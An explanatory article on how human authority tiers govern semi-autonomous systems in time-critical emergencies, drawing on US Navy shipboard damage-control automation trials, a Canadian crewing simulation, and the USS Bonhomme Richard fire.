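# Tiered human authority over semi-autonomous systems in time-critical emergencies

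## What does it mean to have authority over a machine that can act by itself?

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that can sense, decide and act on some matters alone while people keep authority over others. Ships, power stations, electricity grids and aircraft have used such systems for decades, and software agents built on large AI models are now another example. The people with authority over these systems usually form a chain of command. Each level with defined powers over the machine is an authority tier, such as the operator on the spot, the control room, the unit's commander or a distant headquarters. This division of powers causes little trouble in routine operation because there is time to ask. In an emergency, the machine may be able to act within seconds while the person entitled to decide is minutes away, and the damage may have cut the telephone line between them.

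*DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003), a US Navy study of fighting shipboard fires with smaller crews, estimates how fast fire would spread through a destroyer that survives a hit from a medium-sized anti-ship missile. The warhead bursts in the communications centre and tears openings into the combat information centre above and a machinery room below. Within about five minutes, all three may reach flashover, the point at which nearly everything combustible in a compartment is burning. Heat then passes through the steel deck and ignites the contents of the compartment overhead at about ten minutes. Compartments to the side catch fire at about fourteen minutes. If nobody intervenes, eleven compartments have flashed over by minute twenty-one. The Navy drew these planning figures from a damage model, fire experiments and the record of the missile attack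 on the frigate USS Stark. A real fire could be slower, or faster where fuel has spilled.

The same hit may break the fire main, the pipe that feeds the ship's hoses. Sea water then pours into the ship through the break, and hoses beyond it lose pressure when the crew needs them. Someone or something has to close the valves on either side of the break. A motor with a pressure sensor can do that without help. The question of authority is whether it should wait for somebody's agreement, and whose.

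### One valve under different rules

Under approval, which researchers call management by consent, the computer detects the break, proposes to close the valve and waits for a person to agree. Under veto, which they call management by exception, the computer announces that it will close the valve and does so unless a person objects in time. Under override, a person stops, reverses or replaces an action the computer has already begun, for instance by reopening the valve because a hose team has just lost its water.

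Pre-authorization is permission that a person gives before an emergency for a stated action under stated conditions. A captain might allow the computer to isolate any break in the fire main while the crew is at battle stations, but require it to wait for approval at other times.

Choosing the operating mode is also a form of authority, though it is easy to miss because it involves no command to a particular valve. Williams and colleagues describe a fire main aboard the Navy's test ship ex-USS Shadwell with seventeen isolation valves, eight of which had their own pressure sensors and processors. In "reflexive" mode, each of these eight opened or closed based only on its local readings. In the other automatic mode, a central computer collected the readings and compared flows across the network, which located and isolated a break faster. People could also operate valves by remote control. For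 the 2001 demonstrations, the team chose the central computer, which isolated breaks without waiting for human approval, but the damage control officer, who directs the ship's response to fire and flooding, could override it. The same valve was thus subject to both pre-authorization and override. The software also had a setting that changed the priorities guiding the whole damage-control effort: "Save the Ship" for peacetime fires and "Maintain Mission Capability" for the missile hit.

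In practice, these rules differ when nobody answers. Under approval, the valve stays open and the flooding continues, while under veto it closes. With override alone, the valve closes and stays closed until somebody notices a reason to reopen it. That is tolerable for a valve, but much less so for an action nobody can reverse. Pre-authorization needs no answer, but it covers only the conditions its author foresaw.

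### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers have usually described such arrangements with a scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their subject was the remotely operated underwater vehicle, and the interest of giving it a computer was that it could then work alone for short periods between an operator's instructions. In paraphrase, the ten levels run as follows:

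1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
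7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. From level 7 upward, the scale mostly ranks how much the person learns afterwards, which matters for override because people cannot reverse an action they don't know about. Pre-authorization has no level of its own, but it can move a machine from level 5 to level 7 for one action under one set of conditions, leaving its level otherwise unchanged.

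A single number also leaves out a good deal about the machine. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. On the Shadwell, for example, describing the whole ship as "level 6" would have been wrong for both the fire main and smoke systems. For a break in the fire main, the computer handled all four stages, subject to override. For smoke, it gathered and analysed the data and recommended starting the extraction system, but the damage control officer had to throw a switch to start it.

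*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from researchers who study autonomous software agents, still gives the ten-level scale as the canonical example of its kind and notes that decision authority may vary across the same four stages. It also observes that people who give an AI agent a long task tend to specify the result they want far more clearly than which decisions they want to keep for themselves.

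Both the scale and its revision refer to "the human", which is enough when one operator controls one vehicle. In a hierarchy, the most important thing to know is which person must approve an action, and neither scheme specifies this. At level 5, the machine "carries it out if the person approves", but that person could be a sailor at a console who replies in two seconds or a captain who is busy with a second incoming missile. The schemes also don't settle what the machine should do when two people with some claim to authority give it different answers.

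### Four tiers on a warship

A warship's damage-control organisation is a good model of a hierarchy because navies have written down who does what. Much of the detail here comes from *Improved Damage Surveillance Installations for In-Service Warships* (Hudson and Duffy, 1998), which describes British frigates and destroyers. Hudson and Duffy were arguing for a new computer network, so they had reason to dwell on the faults of the existing arrangement, though they based their proposals on interviews with naval staff.

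The lowest tier consists of the investigators, hose teams and repair party leaders at the scene. They may be the only people on the ship who know whether a door is hot, but they cannot see the rest of the ship. Hudson and Duffy point out that people who report early often know they have lost a system but not which failure caused the loss. They can respond in seconds to anything within arm's reach, but they have to walk to anything farther away, possibly through smoke and past doors that the blast has jammed.

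The control room, which the US Navy calls damage control central and the Royal Navy calls HQ1, is the tier above. In the US training text *Damage Control Assistant*, the officer of that title (here called the damage control officer) is the overall coordinator, who directs the repair parties and keeps the commanding officer informed. In the Royal Navy, the marine engineer officer is in charge of HQ1 as a whole while the damage control officer directs the fire and repair parties, and the two spend time agreeing on priorities. Only this tier has a view of the whole ship, but much of its information is second-hand. Hudson and Duffy describe voice circuits overcrowded with reports and operators who cannot mark up the incident board, a plan of the ship showing damage, as fast as the news arrives. Even the routine check that every post has its people and equipment takes several minutes.

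The control room can act almost at once when it has a working sensor and a remote valve, but an order to a hose team takes longer. In the organisation that Williams and colleagues tested, the officer told a console operator, who telephoned a communicator at the repair station. The communicator told the casualty coordinator there, who radioed the team leader.

The captain, at the next tier, wants to know how the damage affects the ship's ability to fight, move and float. On a British ship, the weapons engineer officer stands close by in the operations room and filters the reports into short briefings. The captain can therefore answer a well-prepared question quickly, but someone has to prepare it, and in battle the captain must also attend to the enemy. Some questions go to the captain regardless. According to the US training text *Repair Parties and Teams*, damage control central judges whether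 fire threatens the ammunition magazines enough to justify flooding them, and recommends action to the commanding officer. Flooding a magazine by mistake is more serious than closing the wrong valve, because it can leave a ship without ammunition in the middle of a fight.

A distant headquarters sees only what the ship sends it, which may be nothing during the first ten minutes of a fire. US Navy rules allow for this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a commanding officer who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must immediately report the circumstances to the officer who gave the orders. The headquarters exercises its authority over the fire mostly through the orders it gave beforehand. Mission command, the military doctrine of stating a purpose and leaving the method to subordinates, adopts this approach as a principle.

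### The time budget

Whether a tier can usefully decide on an action depends on that action's time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the moment when the action no longer helps. In the missile timetable, cooling the deck above the combat information centre has a budget of about ten minutes, because after that the room overhead is on fire. Cooling the walls to the side has a budget of about fourteen minutes. Spraying the room where the warhead burst has no deadline, because that room is already lost.

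Detecting the hazard, reporting it, deciding what to do, sending the order and carrying it out must all fit within the time available. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators take three minutes to find and report the fire, the control room takes two to make sense of the report, the captain takes one to hear the question and answer it, and the order takes two to travel back down. That leaves a hose team two of the original ten minutes to reach the deck and start cooling it, so the scheme is close to failing even though the captain answers quickly.

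A veto works only if the machine can wait long enough for people to learn of the planned action and object, and still act in time. Some hazards don't allow for such a wait, so a veto gives people no real control over the machine's response to them.

A modest automatic action can give people more time to decide whether to take a more dangerous one. For example, if a machine sprays water mist on the compartments around a fire, it may keep them from igniting, which gives the officer longer to decide whether to send people in.

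### When communications fail

Damage reduces the budget by degrading communications. Messages arrive late when a voice circuit is crowded, and are lost when a wire is cut. False or stale reports are worse to deal with because they look like good ones. For example, a sensor may give a plausible wrong number, or the incident board may show a hose team in the passage it left five minutes ago.

The Shadwell experimenters simulated sensor damage. For a destroyed sensor, they fed the supervisory computer a reading of −5000, the value their equipment gave for an open circuit. For a faulty one, they added random errors of up to 50 per cent or multiplied the true reading by a random number between −50 and +50. An error that makes a 100-degree compartment read 60 is harder to spot than a reading of −5000 degrees, and it makes the compartment seem safer than it is. The planners assumed that the ship's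 computer network had survived the hit or repaired itself, so the demonstrations did not test a complete break between the computer and the control room.

Communication delays do the most harm to approval, because the machine must wait for an answer before it acts. If communication is lost, a machine that needs approval cannot act, while one subject only to veto can act unchecked, whatever the designers intended. A false report undermines both approval and veto, because the person may promptly give the wrong answer or see no reason to object.

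### Authority, ability and accountability

Authority is permission to act, ability is having the skill, time and information to do so, and accountability is having to answer for the result. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, treat these as distinct parts of the control of machines. One of their examples is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped to drive a sudden fall. The programs' owners had the authority to stop them, but the fall was too fast for people to manage. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that an AI agent achieves little by passing a decision up to a person who lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

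Naval law does not quite follow the principle, which seems fair, that nobody should have more authority than ability or answer for more than they had authority over. The Code of Federal Regulations makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute" unless competent authority or the regulations themselves provide otherwise. The officer may delegate authority for details but remains responsible for the safety of the whole command. A captain therefore answers for a valve that closed in the first minute of a fire, before anyone could have reported the break. The captain's real opportunity to control that valve came earlier, when deciding which mode it would run in and who could change the mode or override it.

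## How much time does human approval cost in a shipboard fire?

On a warship with working sensors and remote controls, waiting for a person's approval seems to take between a few seconds and about two minutes. This estimate comes from the US Navy's DC-ARM trials. Crews in those trials who lacked this equipment lost far more time finding and reaching the damage.

Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) was the Navy's effort to cut a destroyer's damage-control organisation from 105 people to 45. The Navy tested ways to do this aboard the ex-USS Shadwell in September of 1998, 2000 and 2001, using real fires and serving sailors. The trials weren't designed to measure how long human approval takes, but the Navy handed work over to the computer in stages, so comparing the three years gives at least a rough idea.

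### From hoses and telephones to automatic valves

*Results of 1998 DC-ARM/ISFE Demonstration Tests* (Williams, Tatem and colleagues, 2000) describes the first trial as a baseline for what a crew could do with the technology already at sea. The crew had no supervisory control system, the central computer that later gathered sensor readings and operated the valves. Investigators inspected the damage and reported what they found, and the officer in the control room pieced the reports together. The planners thought that after a missile hit, the crew should isolate a break in the fire main within eight minutes, have cooling in place above the fire within nine and put the fire out within thirty-three.

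For the 2000 trial, the team added the supervisory computer along with cameras, door sensors, remote controls and a water mist system, which sprays fine droplets at high pressure. The software displayed suggestions, but the officer still had to order each remote action aloud, and an assistant then worked the control.

In 2001, the computer ran the water mist as well as the fire main by itself, subject to override. The officer still had to switch on the smoke ejection system, a set of fans that clears smoke from the passageways. The officer also decided whether to send people to cool a wall with a hose, attack a fire or look behind a door.

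Williams and colleagues summarise the missile-hit scenarios of the three years as follows.

| Task | 1998: no supervisory computer | 2000: a person orders each remote action | 2001: automatic mist and fire main, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the compartments hit by the blast | 18 min | 3.3 s | 3.75 s |
| Isolate a break in the fire main | 13 min 15 s | 1 min 48 s | 1 min 22 s |
| Set cooling above the fire | 19 min 23 s (hoses) | 2 min 35 s (mist) | 25 s (mist) |
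| Set cooling beside the fire with mist | no mist fitted | 1 min 48 s | 25 s |
| Set cooling beside the fire with hoses | 13 min | 6 min 15 s | 4 min 48 s |
| Put out the fires in the blast area | 62 min | 40 min | 37 min |

The figure of 3.75 seconds for identifying the blast area looks too low, because the logs of the four missile-hit runs in 2001 show times between 5 and 21 seconds. Either way, the task had gone from taking minutes to taking seconds. The 25 seconds for mist in 2001 is the time until the computer had armed the system in the surrounding compartments, but water flowed only when a compartment reached 60 °C. In 1998, the hose teams could not always hold the positions they took beside the fire.

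### Most of the gain came before the Navy removed approval

Isolating a break in the fire main took 11 minutes 27 seconds less in 2000 than in 1998, with a person still giving the order. Making the valves automatic saved another 26 seconds, or about 48 seconds if the response is timed to when the valves closed, which took about a minute in 2001, rather than to when the officer's screen showed the result. By either measure, more than nine-tenths of the improvement came before the valves were automated.

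Even the 26 seconds is doubtful, because the 2001 figure is the average of only three runs, which took 98, 57 and 91 seconds. The fastest and slowest runs differ by 41 seconds, more than the difference between the two years, so a slightly different set of runs could have shown the automatic valves to be no faster than the officer.

The effect of human approval is clearer for water mist, where it added roughly one and a half to two minutes. Without a person in the sequence, the time to set cooling fell from 155 seconds to 25 above the fire and from 108 seconds to 25 beside it. A plausible reason is that the officer had to order mist for several compartments while other demands were arriving, whereas the computer could arm them all at once.

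How much two minutes matter depends on the time available. The missile timetable gives a crew ten minutes above the blast area and fourteen beside it. The 1998 crew was too late above the fire, while the 2000 crew had more than seven minutes to spare, even though every action waited for an order. Removing approval in 2001 widened a margin that was already comfortable.

Real fires did not always follow the timetable, however. In two of the 2001 runs, material in the Tomahawk missile equipment room ignited after about three and a half minutes. The test team had encouraged this by aiming a burner at the wall and stacking wood on the other side, but a warhead might have a similar effect. The computer turned on the mist 38 seconds after ignition in one run and 31 seconds after in the other. By then the room was above 200 °C, and the mist cooled it to about 50 °C. A two-minute delay for approval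 would have mattered much more in these runs than in the timetable.

The time in the row for hose teams fell from thirteen minutes to under five, even though people ordered and set this cooling in all three years. The improvement presumably came from better information alone, as the officer knew sooner where to send the teams and which hydrants had water.

### How long people took to decide

The 2001 trials also included small peacetime fires, whose logs allow a more direct measurement. When the computer displayed a fire, a watch supervisor in the control room dispatched a response team by announcing the fire over the ship's loudspeakers. In six such alarms, the announcement came 2, 5, 6, 11, 26 and 90 seconds after the display.

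The team then took between 14 and 92 seconds to arrive, and in five of the six cases the journey took longer than the decision. The exception was the ninety-second one, a smouldering mattress. Even then, the team reached it before the fire detector had met its own condition for an alarm, which was three high readings in a row. (The computer had displayed the fire after only one.)

These times are for a supervisor who was expecting a fire and had one or two alarms to consider, so they are probably close to the best a person can do.

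The supervisor's judgement also had some value, which timings don't measure. In one test, the safety team set off the detectors by grinding paint off a steel wall, and the computer displayed a recommendation to send the response team. The supervisor saw on camera that there was no fire and sent nobody. Asking for approval was useful here because the supervisor had information that the detector lacked. In another test, welding caused the false alarm, and the network was too slow to give the supervisor a picture in time. The team went and found no fire, so asking for approval had added eleven seconds without preventing an unnecessary response.

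During the missile-hit runs, some decisions took much longer. In run arm3w05, the computer displayed a recommendation at 3 minutes 12 seconds to begin an indirect attack, in which a hose team sprays into a burning room through an opening above without going in. The officer ordered the attack more than nine minutes later, at 12 minutes 45 seconds, when the fires seemed to be contained, because the test plan put containment first. The delay kept the communications centre hot for longer. Its temperature had passed 500 °C before the attack and fell below 300 °C soon after the spraying began. The log is not enough to judge whether an earlier attack would have been wise, because that depends on tactics and the safety of the hose team.

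### A missile hit, minute by minute

Demonstration arm3w07 was the first run to combine a broken fire main with flooding in a machinery space. Its log shows automatic actions and human decisions side by side.

At time zero, the test team lit the fires and began sending the computer false readings for the sensors that a missile would have damaged. By 19 seconds, the computer had marked out the blast area but wrongly included a small vestibule where the sensor readings were false. By 27 seconds, it had armed the mist in six surrounding compartments. At 31 seconds, the officer began briefing the investigators.

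The test team opened a break in the fire main at 1 minute 11 seconds. The computer identified a probable break 17 seconds later, started to close valves, and isolated the break after another 40 seconds. The whole sequence took 57 seconds, the fastest isolation of the series, and no human approved any step. But the computer shut off more pipe than it needed to, because one valve had a badly adjusted pressure sensor and the software misinterpreted the effects of the flooding. A hose supplied by the extra stretch would have lost water.

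At 1 minute 13 seconds, the computer displayed a recommendation to put hose teams in the passageways on the second deck, where there was no mist. The officer gave the order four seconds later. The report that the teams were in place came at 8 minutes 22 seconds. Approval accounted for four seconds of the more than seven minutes between the recommendation and the report. In the other three runs, the same report came less than four minutes after the hit. The loss of the extra stretch of fire main may have slowed the teams, or the report itself may have been late.

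In 2001, smoke ejection was the only installed system that a person had to switch on. The coordinator at the repair station asked for it at 7 minutes 50 seconds, and the officer switched it on within 15 seconds. The sensors in the passageways had not yet detected any smoke, and the passageways stayed clear for the rest of the run.

In arm3w05 the order of events was reversed. The sensors detected smoke at 11 minutes 19 seconds, a recommendation appeared within five seconds, and the officer switched on the fans 22 seconds after the detection. The air was clear 25 seconds later. People were in smoke for only 47 seconds, but they spent nearly half of that time waiting for the officer to turn on the fans. In a third run, arm3w06, the fans started about three minutes after smoke was first reported in an office.

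The mist system in arm3w07 had a fault that neither the computer nor the officer fixed for nearly fourteen minutes. At 2 minutes 18 seconds, the computer sent the signal to spray the chief petty officers' living space, directly above the fire, but the valve stuck shut. The temperature there kept rising and eventually passed 200 °C. At about four minutes, the officer asked investigators to check the compartment. By 10 minutes 14 seconds they had not answered, so the officer sent a second team, which reported at 14 minutes 12 seconds that the space was hot but not on fire. The valve came free at 16 minutes 14 seconds. Getting a report from that one room took about ten minutes, far longer than the officer spent on any decision.

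The officer and the computer also adjusted the mist in an engineering storeroom during this run. In boundary-cooling mode, the system sprays about a third of the time, while in fire-suppression mode it sprays continuously until the room cools or someone asks for it to stop. A graph of the storeroom's temperature shows that the officer switched the mist to fire suppression and the computer switched it back to boundary cooling.

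### A false alarm and a dry pipe

Demonstration arm3w08 is the best evidence on override, because the officer corrected one mistake by the computer and had great difficulty seeing another.

About a minute after the simulated hit, electrical interference made a temperature sensor in the combat systems maintenance room briefly read high. The computer classed this as a fire and switched the mist there from boundary cooling to fire suppression. At 2 minutes 44 seconds, the officer checked the camera, saw no fire, and switched it back. The system could therefore have sprayed a room full of electronics unnecessarily for up to a minute and three-quarters. Letting the computer act first carries this risk, but it was small here because the officer could see the room and reverse the action.

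The camera also let the officer spot the fire before the computer did. When material in the engineering storeroom caught fire at 5 minutes 23 seconds, the officer saw the flames on the screen. The computer classed the room as on fire 50 seconds after ignition and turned on continuous mist 45 seconds after that, by which time the temperature had passed 150 °C. The mist then cooled the room to about 50 °C within three minutes. At 12 minutes 58 seconds, investigators inside asked for the mist to stop so that they could work. The computer had no way to detect that people were trying to see through the spray. The control room shut the mist off eight seconds after the request, and the officer turned it back on after about a minute and a half.

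The dry pipe was again in the chief petty officers' living space, where the test team had shut off the branch of the mist system before the run without telling the control room. At about six minutes the team lit the bedding. The computer sent the signal for mist, but no water came out. No sensor could confirm that the valves had opened or that water was flowing, and smoke blocked the camera's view of the room. The computer responded to the rising temperature by signaling for more mist from the closed branch. By about eleven minutes the room had passed 232 °C, and it later came close to 300 °C.

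Williams and colleagues give two accounts of when the control room understood the problem with the pipe. In one account, its staff still did not know at about eleven minutes. In the other, the officer had guessed by 8 minutes 27 seconds and therefore ordered a hose team into the passage outside. The officer certainly gave that order, and it was right whether the officer had diagnosed the problem or was only being careful about a fire that would not go out.

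Without a flow reading, the display gave the impression that the mist was running, so the officer's authority to override was of little use. Requiring approval would not have helped either, since a person would readily have approved mist for a burning room and then believed it was running.

Sometimes an override did not take effect. In arm3w06, the control room tried to turn on the mist in the engineering storeroom, but the computer did not respond, and Williams and colleagues could not explain why. The failure was harmless only because the officer was acting on false sensor readings and the storeroom was actually below 50 °C.

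People also put errors into the system. In arm3w05, investigators reported that the door to the engineering storeroom was hot, and the control room entered this into the computer as a fire. The computer sprayed the room, which was not burning, before the officer cleared the entry twelve minutes later. In the same run, a sensor spike produced a false report of a large fire in a passageway, and the computer recommended sending a team to contain it. The officer first sent investigators, who reported after about five and a half minutes that there was no fire. Because the recommendation needed approval, the ship did not send one of its few hose teams to the wrong place.

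### What the trials leave open

The three years differed in more than the approval rule. The number of participants went from 27 to 21 to 24. The burning area grew from 113 square metres in 1998 to 200 in the later years, and the later crews had more walls and decks to keep cool. They did better despite the larger fires, but sensors, cameras, mist, remote valves and new procedures all arrived between the first trial and the second. The trials therefore show the combined effect of these changes, including the eleven minutes saved on the fire main, but not how much each one contributed.

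Comparing 2000 with 2001 is a fairer test of approval because the fires and most of the equipment stayed much the same. But the Navy had a year to improve the software and procedures, and it ran only four missile-hit demonstrations in 2001. It also had no crews working with approval in the same week for comparison.

A more serious problem for anyone planning for a real emergency is that the trials' planners assumed the ship would still have power, propulsion and a working computer network after the hit, and that every member of the damage-control organisation would be alive. The trials therefore did not test the loss of communications, although the radios gave trouble anyway. Investigators often could not get through to the control room, and in arm3w05 the officer could not reach one of the two investigation teams and had to send the other.

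These assumptions probably understate how long approval would take on a badly damaged ship, where a request could go unanswered. They also make the central computer look better than it would be, because it needed the same network to read the sensors and close the valves. The valves that could work from their own local readings were a backup, but Williams and colleagues say nobody had properly measured how local and central control compare at full scale. They also admit that the pattern of sensor damage next to the blast area was a best guess.

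To address these gaps, they recommended mist valves that report their position, automatic smoke control, more reliable radios, a fix for the supervisory computer, which had locked up in some tests, and trials comparing local and central control. They also thought the approach was ready for new ships, including the DD(X) design, which became the Zumwalt class of destroyers.

### The Canadian simulation

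A computer simulation can repeat the same fire many times, which would be impractical on a real ship. In *Analysis of a simulation experiment on optimized crewing for damage control*, Chow (2012) analysed a model that Canadian researchers had built in 2008. It represented damage control as a network of tasks, such as detecting a fire, closing doors and confirming that the fire was out. Each task took a random time within a range, and a sailor could do only one task at a time. A separate physical model from the US Naval Research Laboratory calculated how fire and smoke spread while the crew worked.

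Chow compared three packages of crew and equipment. The baseline had 160 people available for damage control and the technology of ships that entered service in the 1980s. The medium-automation package had 120 people, and the full-automation package had 70. Chow also tested both automated packages with automation that was only 75 per cent reliable. The model ran 25 times in each configuration.

In the medium scenario, the ship had two small fires and a ten-centimetre-wide hole one metre below the waterline, but no casualties. In the averages below, the fire response ends when the crew or the automation completes the last fire-fighting task.

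| Package | People available | Fire response | Compartments affected by fire, out of 77 | Flood response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 100% reliable | 70 | 774 s | 4.1 | 1,843 s |
| Full automation, 75% reliable | 70 | 1,282 s | 20.7 | 1,522 s |
| Medium automation, 100% reliable | 120 | 1,817 s | 48.8 | 1,977 s |
| Medium automation, 75% reliable | 120 | 2,033 s | 49.3 | 2,090 s |
| Baseline | 160 | 1,996 s | 48.2 | 1,704 s |

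Full automation finished fighting the fire in well under half the baseline's time, with fewer than half the people. Fire response times for the fully reliable packages hardly changed in a harder scenario with larger fires, a bigger hole and twenty casualties. In that scenario, full automation took 782 seconds and the baseline took 2,037. Even with its reliability cut by a quarter, full automation outperformed fully reliable medium automation.

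The full and medium automation packages required the same human approvals in at least two places, so the 1,043-second difference between them shouldn't be read as the time that approval takes. In both, the system could shut down the ventilation around a fire and close the isolation valves only if the damage-control operator agreed. At the baseline, people did these jobs themselves. Among other differences, full automation added a water mist system to hold the fire within its boundaries and had more sensors for flooding and hull damage than medium automation.

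Chow points out that crew size changed along with the equipment, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of the machines from the effect of having fewer sailors. Nor can it isolate the effect of human authority, which would require keeping the crew and equipment fixed and changing only whether the valves wait for the operator. The model might have allowed such a test, since the researchers could change the crew and automation settings without rebuilding the network of tasks. Chow suggests a related experiment that would vary crew size while keeping the automation the same.

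In one printed extract from a run of the model, shutting down the ventilation around a fire took 4.5 seconds, locating the fire took 9.2 seconds, and determining the strategy for dealing with it took 259 seconds. The extract is a single draw from the model and does not identify the package, so it is not a measurement of human decision-making. But it suggests that planning a response can take much longer than agreeing to close a valve, which fits the long intervals before the hose attacks on the Shadwell.

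The results show the delay caused by unreliable equipment more clearly. Reducing the reliability of full automation from 100 to 75 per cent added 508 seconds to the fire response in the medium scenario. That is about four times the largest time saving associated with removing approval in the Shadwell trials. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but a navy with money for only one improvement might do better to buy more reliable valves.

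The flood results are a reason for some caution about the model. In both scenarios, full automation dealt with flooding faster when it was unreliable than when it was perfectly reliable. Chow found no explanation beyond greater variation between runs, and advised checking for a software bug before anyone used the model again. Medium automation also did worse than the baseline against flooding, possibly because of the particular equipment in the package or because there were forty fewer sailors.

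The model also assumes that reliability depends only on the machine. It leaves out the possibility that sailors will distrust a system that has failed them, forget they have it, or hesitate to turn it on. On a real ship, any of these can do more harm than waiting for approval, as happened on USS Bonhomme Richard, whose crew never turned on the foam system during the fire that destroyed the ship in 2020.

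## Why do people with authority sometimes fail to use the automation they have?

People with full authority over a machine may leave it off because they don't know where the control is, believe the machine is broken, or think somebody else has taken charge. All three happened during the fire that destroyed USS Bonhomme Richard in July 2020. The loss of the Norwegian frigate HNoMS Helge Ingstad, which sank after a collision in November 2018, had more to do with doors and hatches than with automation. Its officers were free to close them before leaving the ship but did not understand how important this was. On both ships, people lacked knowledge and working equipment more than permission, so giving authority to a lower tier would not have been enough.

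### The first hours of the Bonhomme Richard fire

The Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship designed to carry marines with their aircraft and vehicles, had been under repair for 19 months. It was at a pier in San Diego when the fire started at about 8 a.m. on Sunday 12 July. About 138 of its more than 1,000 crew were aboard. The command duty officer, who runs the ship in the captain's absence, was doing the job for the first time. The fire began in the lower vehicle hold, among dozens of large cardboard boxes and three fuelled vehicles. Federal investigators concluded that it was arson, although ProPublica reported that the evidence for this was scant.

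The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) gives the fullest account of that morning. Its investigators could not interview most of the key sailors until December, when memories had faded, because a criminal inquiry had priority.

Just after 8 a.m., a sailor noticed that the hold looked foggy, but she smelled no smoke and went on to her quarters. Between 8:10 and 8:15, two other sailors saw white smoke rising from the hold, and one ran to tell the officer of the deck. The officer could have immediately announced a fire to the whole ship, but wanted someone to investigate first because the smoke might have had a harmless cause, such as a diesel generator starting up. Other sailors told investigators they had learned to get "eyes on" a fire before announcing it.

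The officer then asked the control room to make the announcement, heard nothing for about two minutes, and called again. The control room replied that it had already done so. It probably had, but the system's switches were set so that the announcement did not reach some parts of the ship. The officer of the deck made the announcement from the gangway at 8:20, at least ten minutes after the first sign of smoke. The announcing system also had failed relays and cut cables, which the crew had reported in 2017. The Navy planned to replace the system in 2023.

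A dispatcher ashore who overheard radio traffic about a ship fire at 8:26 acted more quickly, sending the base fire department without waiting for a request. The first engine reached the pier at 8:29.

On board, sailors were still looking for the fire and for a hose. One team found no hose at one fire station and a hose with its fitting cut off at another. Of the ship's 216 fire stations, 187 were officially inactive, and most had gone without regular upkeep since the repairs began. The base firefighters brought their own hoses and got one into the hold around 9 a.m., but soon ran low on air. At about 9:15 the command duty officer ordered everyone without breathing apparatus off the ship, and by 9:30 the whole crew was leaving.

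At 9:44 somebody on the pier pressed the emergency buttons that cut power to the after part of the ship. The command duty officer believed the fire was electrical and remembered ordering the power off, but the engineer who supposedly received the order did not remember it. The investigators never identified who pressed the buttons. The only two working fire pumps ran on that power, so the hoses and the foam system lost their water. The electrical fault that had worried the crew was on the forward circuit. Forward power stayed on for another 41 minutes, but using it to run the pumps would have meant sending someone to the pump room to restart them by hand.

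City firefighters first sprayed water on flames at 9:51, in the hold above the original fire. Their commanders saw the smoke worsening and pulled everyone out at 10:37. An explosion shook the ship at 10:50, and the fire burned for four more days.

### What the crew knew about the foam

The sprinklers in the lower hold could spray sea water mixed with firefighting foam. Six pumping stations supplied the foam around the ship, and on 9 July the engineering log listed four of them as out of commission. The crew had restored the other two in April because the ship could not take on fuel without fire protection.

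The captain thought these two stations worked perfectly, and awarded medals to two sailors for restoring them with "zero discrepancies", but several sailors told investigators otherwise. The foam buttons in the control room did not work, apparently because a contractor had not yet connected a cable. Two sailors listed as having done the key check said that they normally signed for such checks even when the equipment failed, and reported the faults by word of mouth. Some buttons elsewhere did work, and a sailor could also open the valves by hand, so someone who knew the system well could probably have used it until the pumps lost power.

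Few people knew it that well. The sailor assigned to operate the foam that morning believed it was "100% up", while the watch supervisor in the control room believed it was completely inoperable. Most crew members interviewed thought it was largely unavailable. The duty emergency team had not used foam in any of its 100 drills in the previous year. Rear Admiral Paul Spedero, who led a wider review of Navy fires, offered reporters a partial explanation. He said the Navy had concentrated on fires at sea, where a ship has its full crew and equipment, and had neglected ships under repair (Schogol, 2021, *Damning investigation into USS Bonhomme Richard fire reveals sailors were totally unprepared*).

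The buttons that released foam into the lower hold were in the hold above, where an open hatch hid them. The Maritime Executive's *Failed Firefighting Response Led to Loss of $1.2B Amphib* (2021) quotes the investigators, who concluded that no crew member they interviewed had considered pressing the button or had "specific knowledge as to the location of the button or its function".

The investigators' own findings don't quite support this. One sailor recalled telling a base firefighter, some time after 9:04, about a plan to turn on the foam in the lower hold. The sailor took the request to the duty fire marshal, who spoke to the command duty officer and came back and said that the foam was unavailable or that they would not use it. Neither the marshal nor the duty officer remembered this. Another sailor recalled the marshal saying later that the smoke was too thick to find the buttons.

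Judging by the interviews the investigators cite, the sailor who asked for foam was the one assigned to operate it. This is the best evidence from either ship that more delegation might have helped, but permission alone would probably not have produced any foam. The operator thought foam could be released from the conflagration stations, the control posts for fighting fires in the ship's largest spaces, but the sailors who had tested the system said the buttons there did not work either.

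The ship's damage control officer got closer to the controls than anyone else with the rank to use them. After arriving from home, the officer went aboard alone and reached the control room at about 9:45, where the consoles were still lit. The officer was preoccupied with a failing breathing regulator and a shrinking air supply, and did not think of the foam. The pumps had already been without power for about a minute.

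Soon after 10 a.m., a group of sailors on the pier worked out which valves to open, and the captain approved their plan to go back aboard and start the foam. Some of the group did not know that the pumps had lost power. The fire then became too dangerous for them to try the plan.

### Who was in command on the pier

The Navy had conflicting rules on who should direct the firefighting. Its fire-safety manual for ships under repair put the captain or duty officer in charge of everything inside the ship, with the fire department in support. Another instruction put the fire department's incident commander in charge of the firefighting, although the captain kept "absolute responsibility" for the ship's safety.

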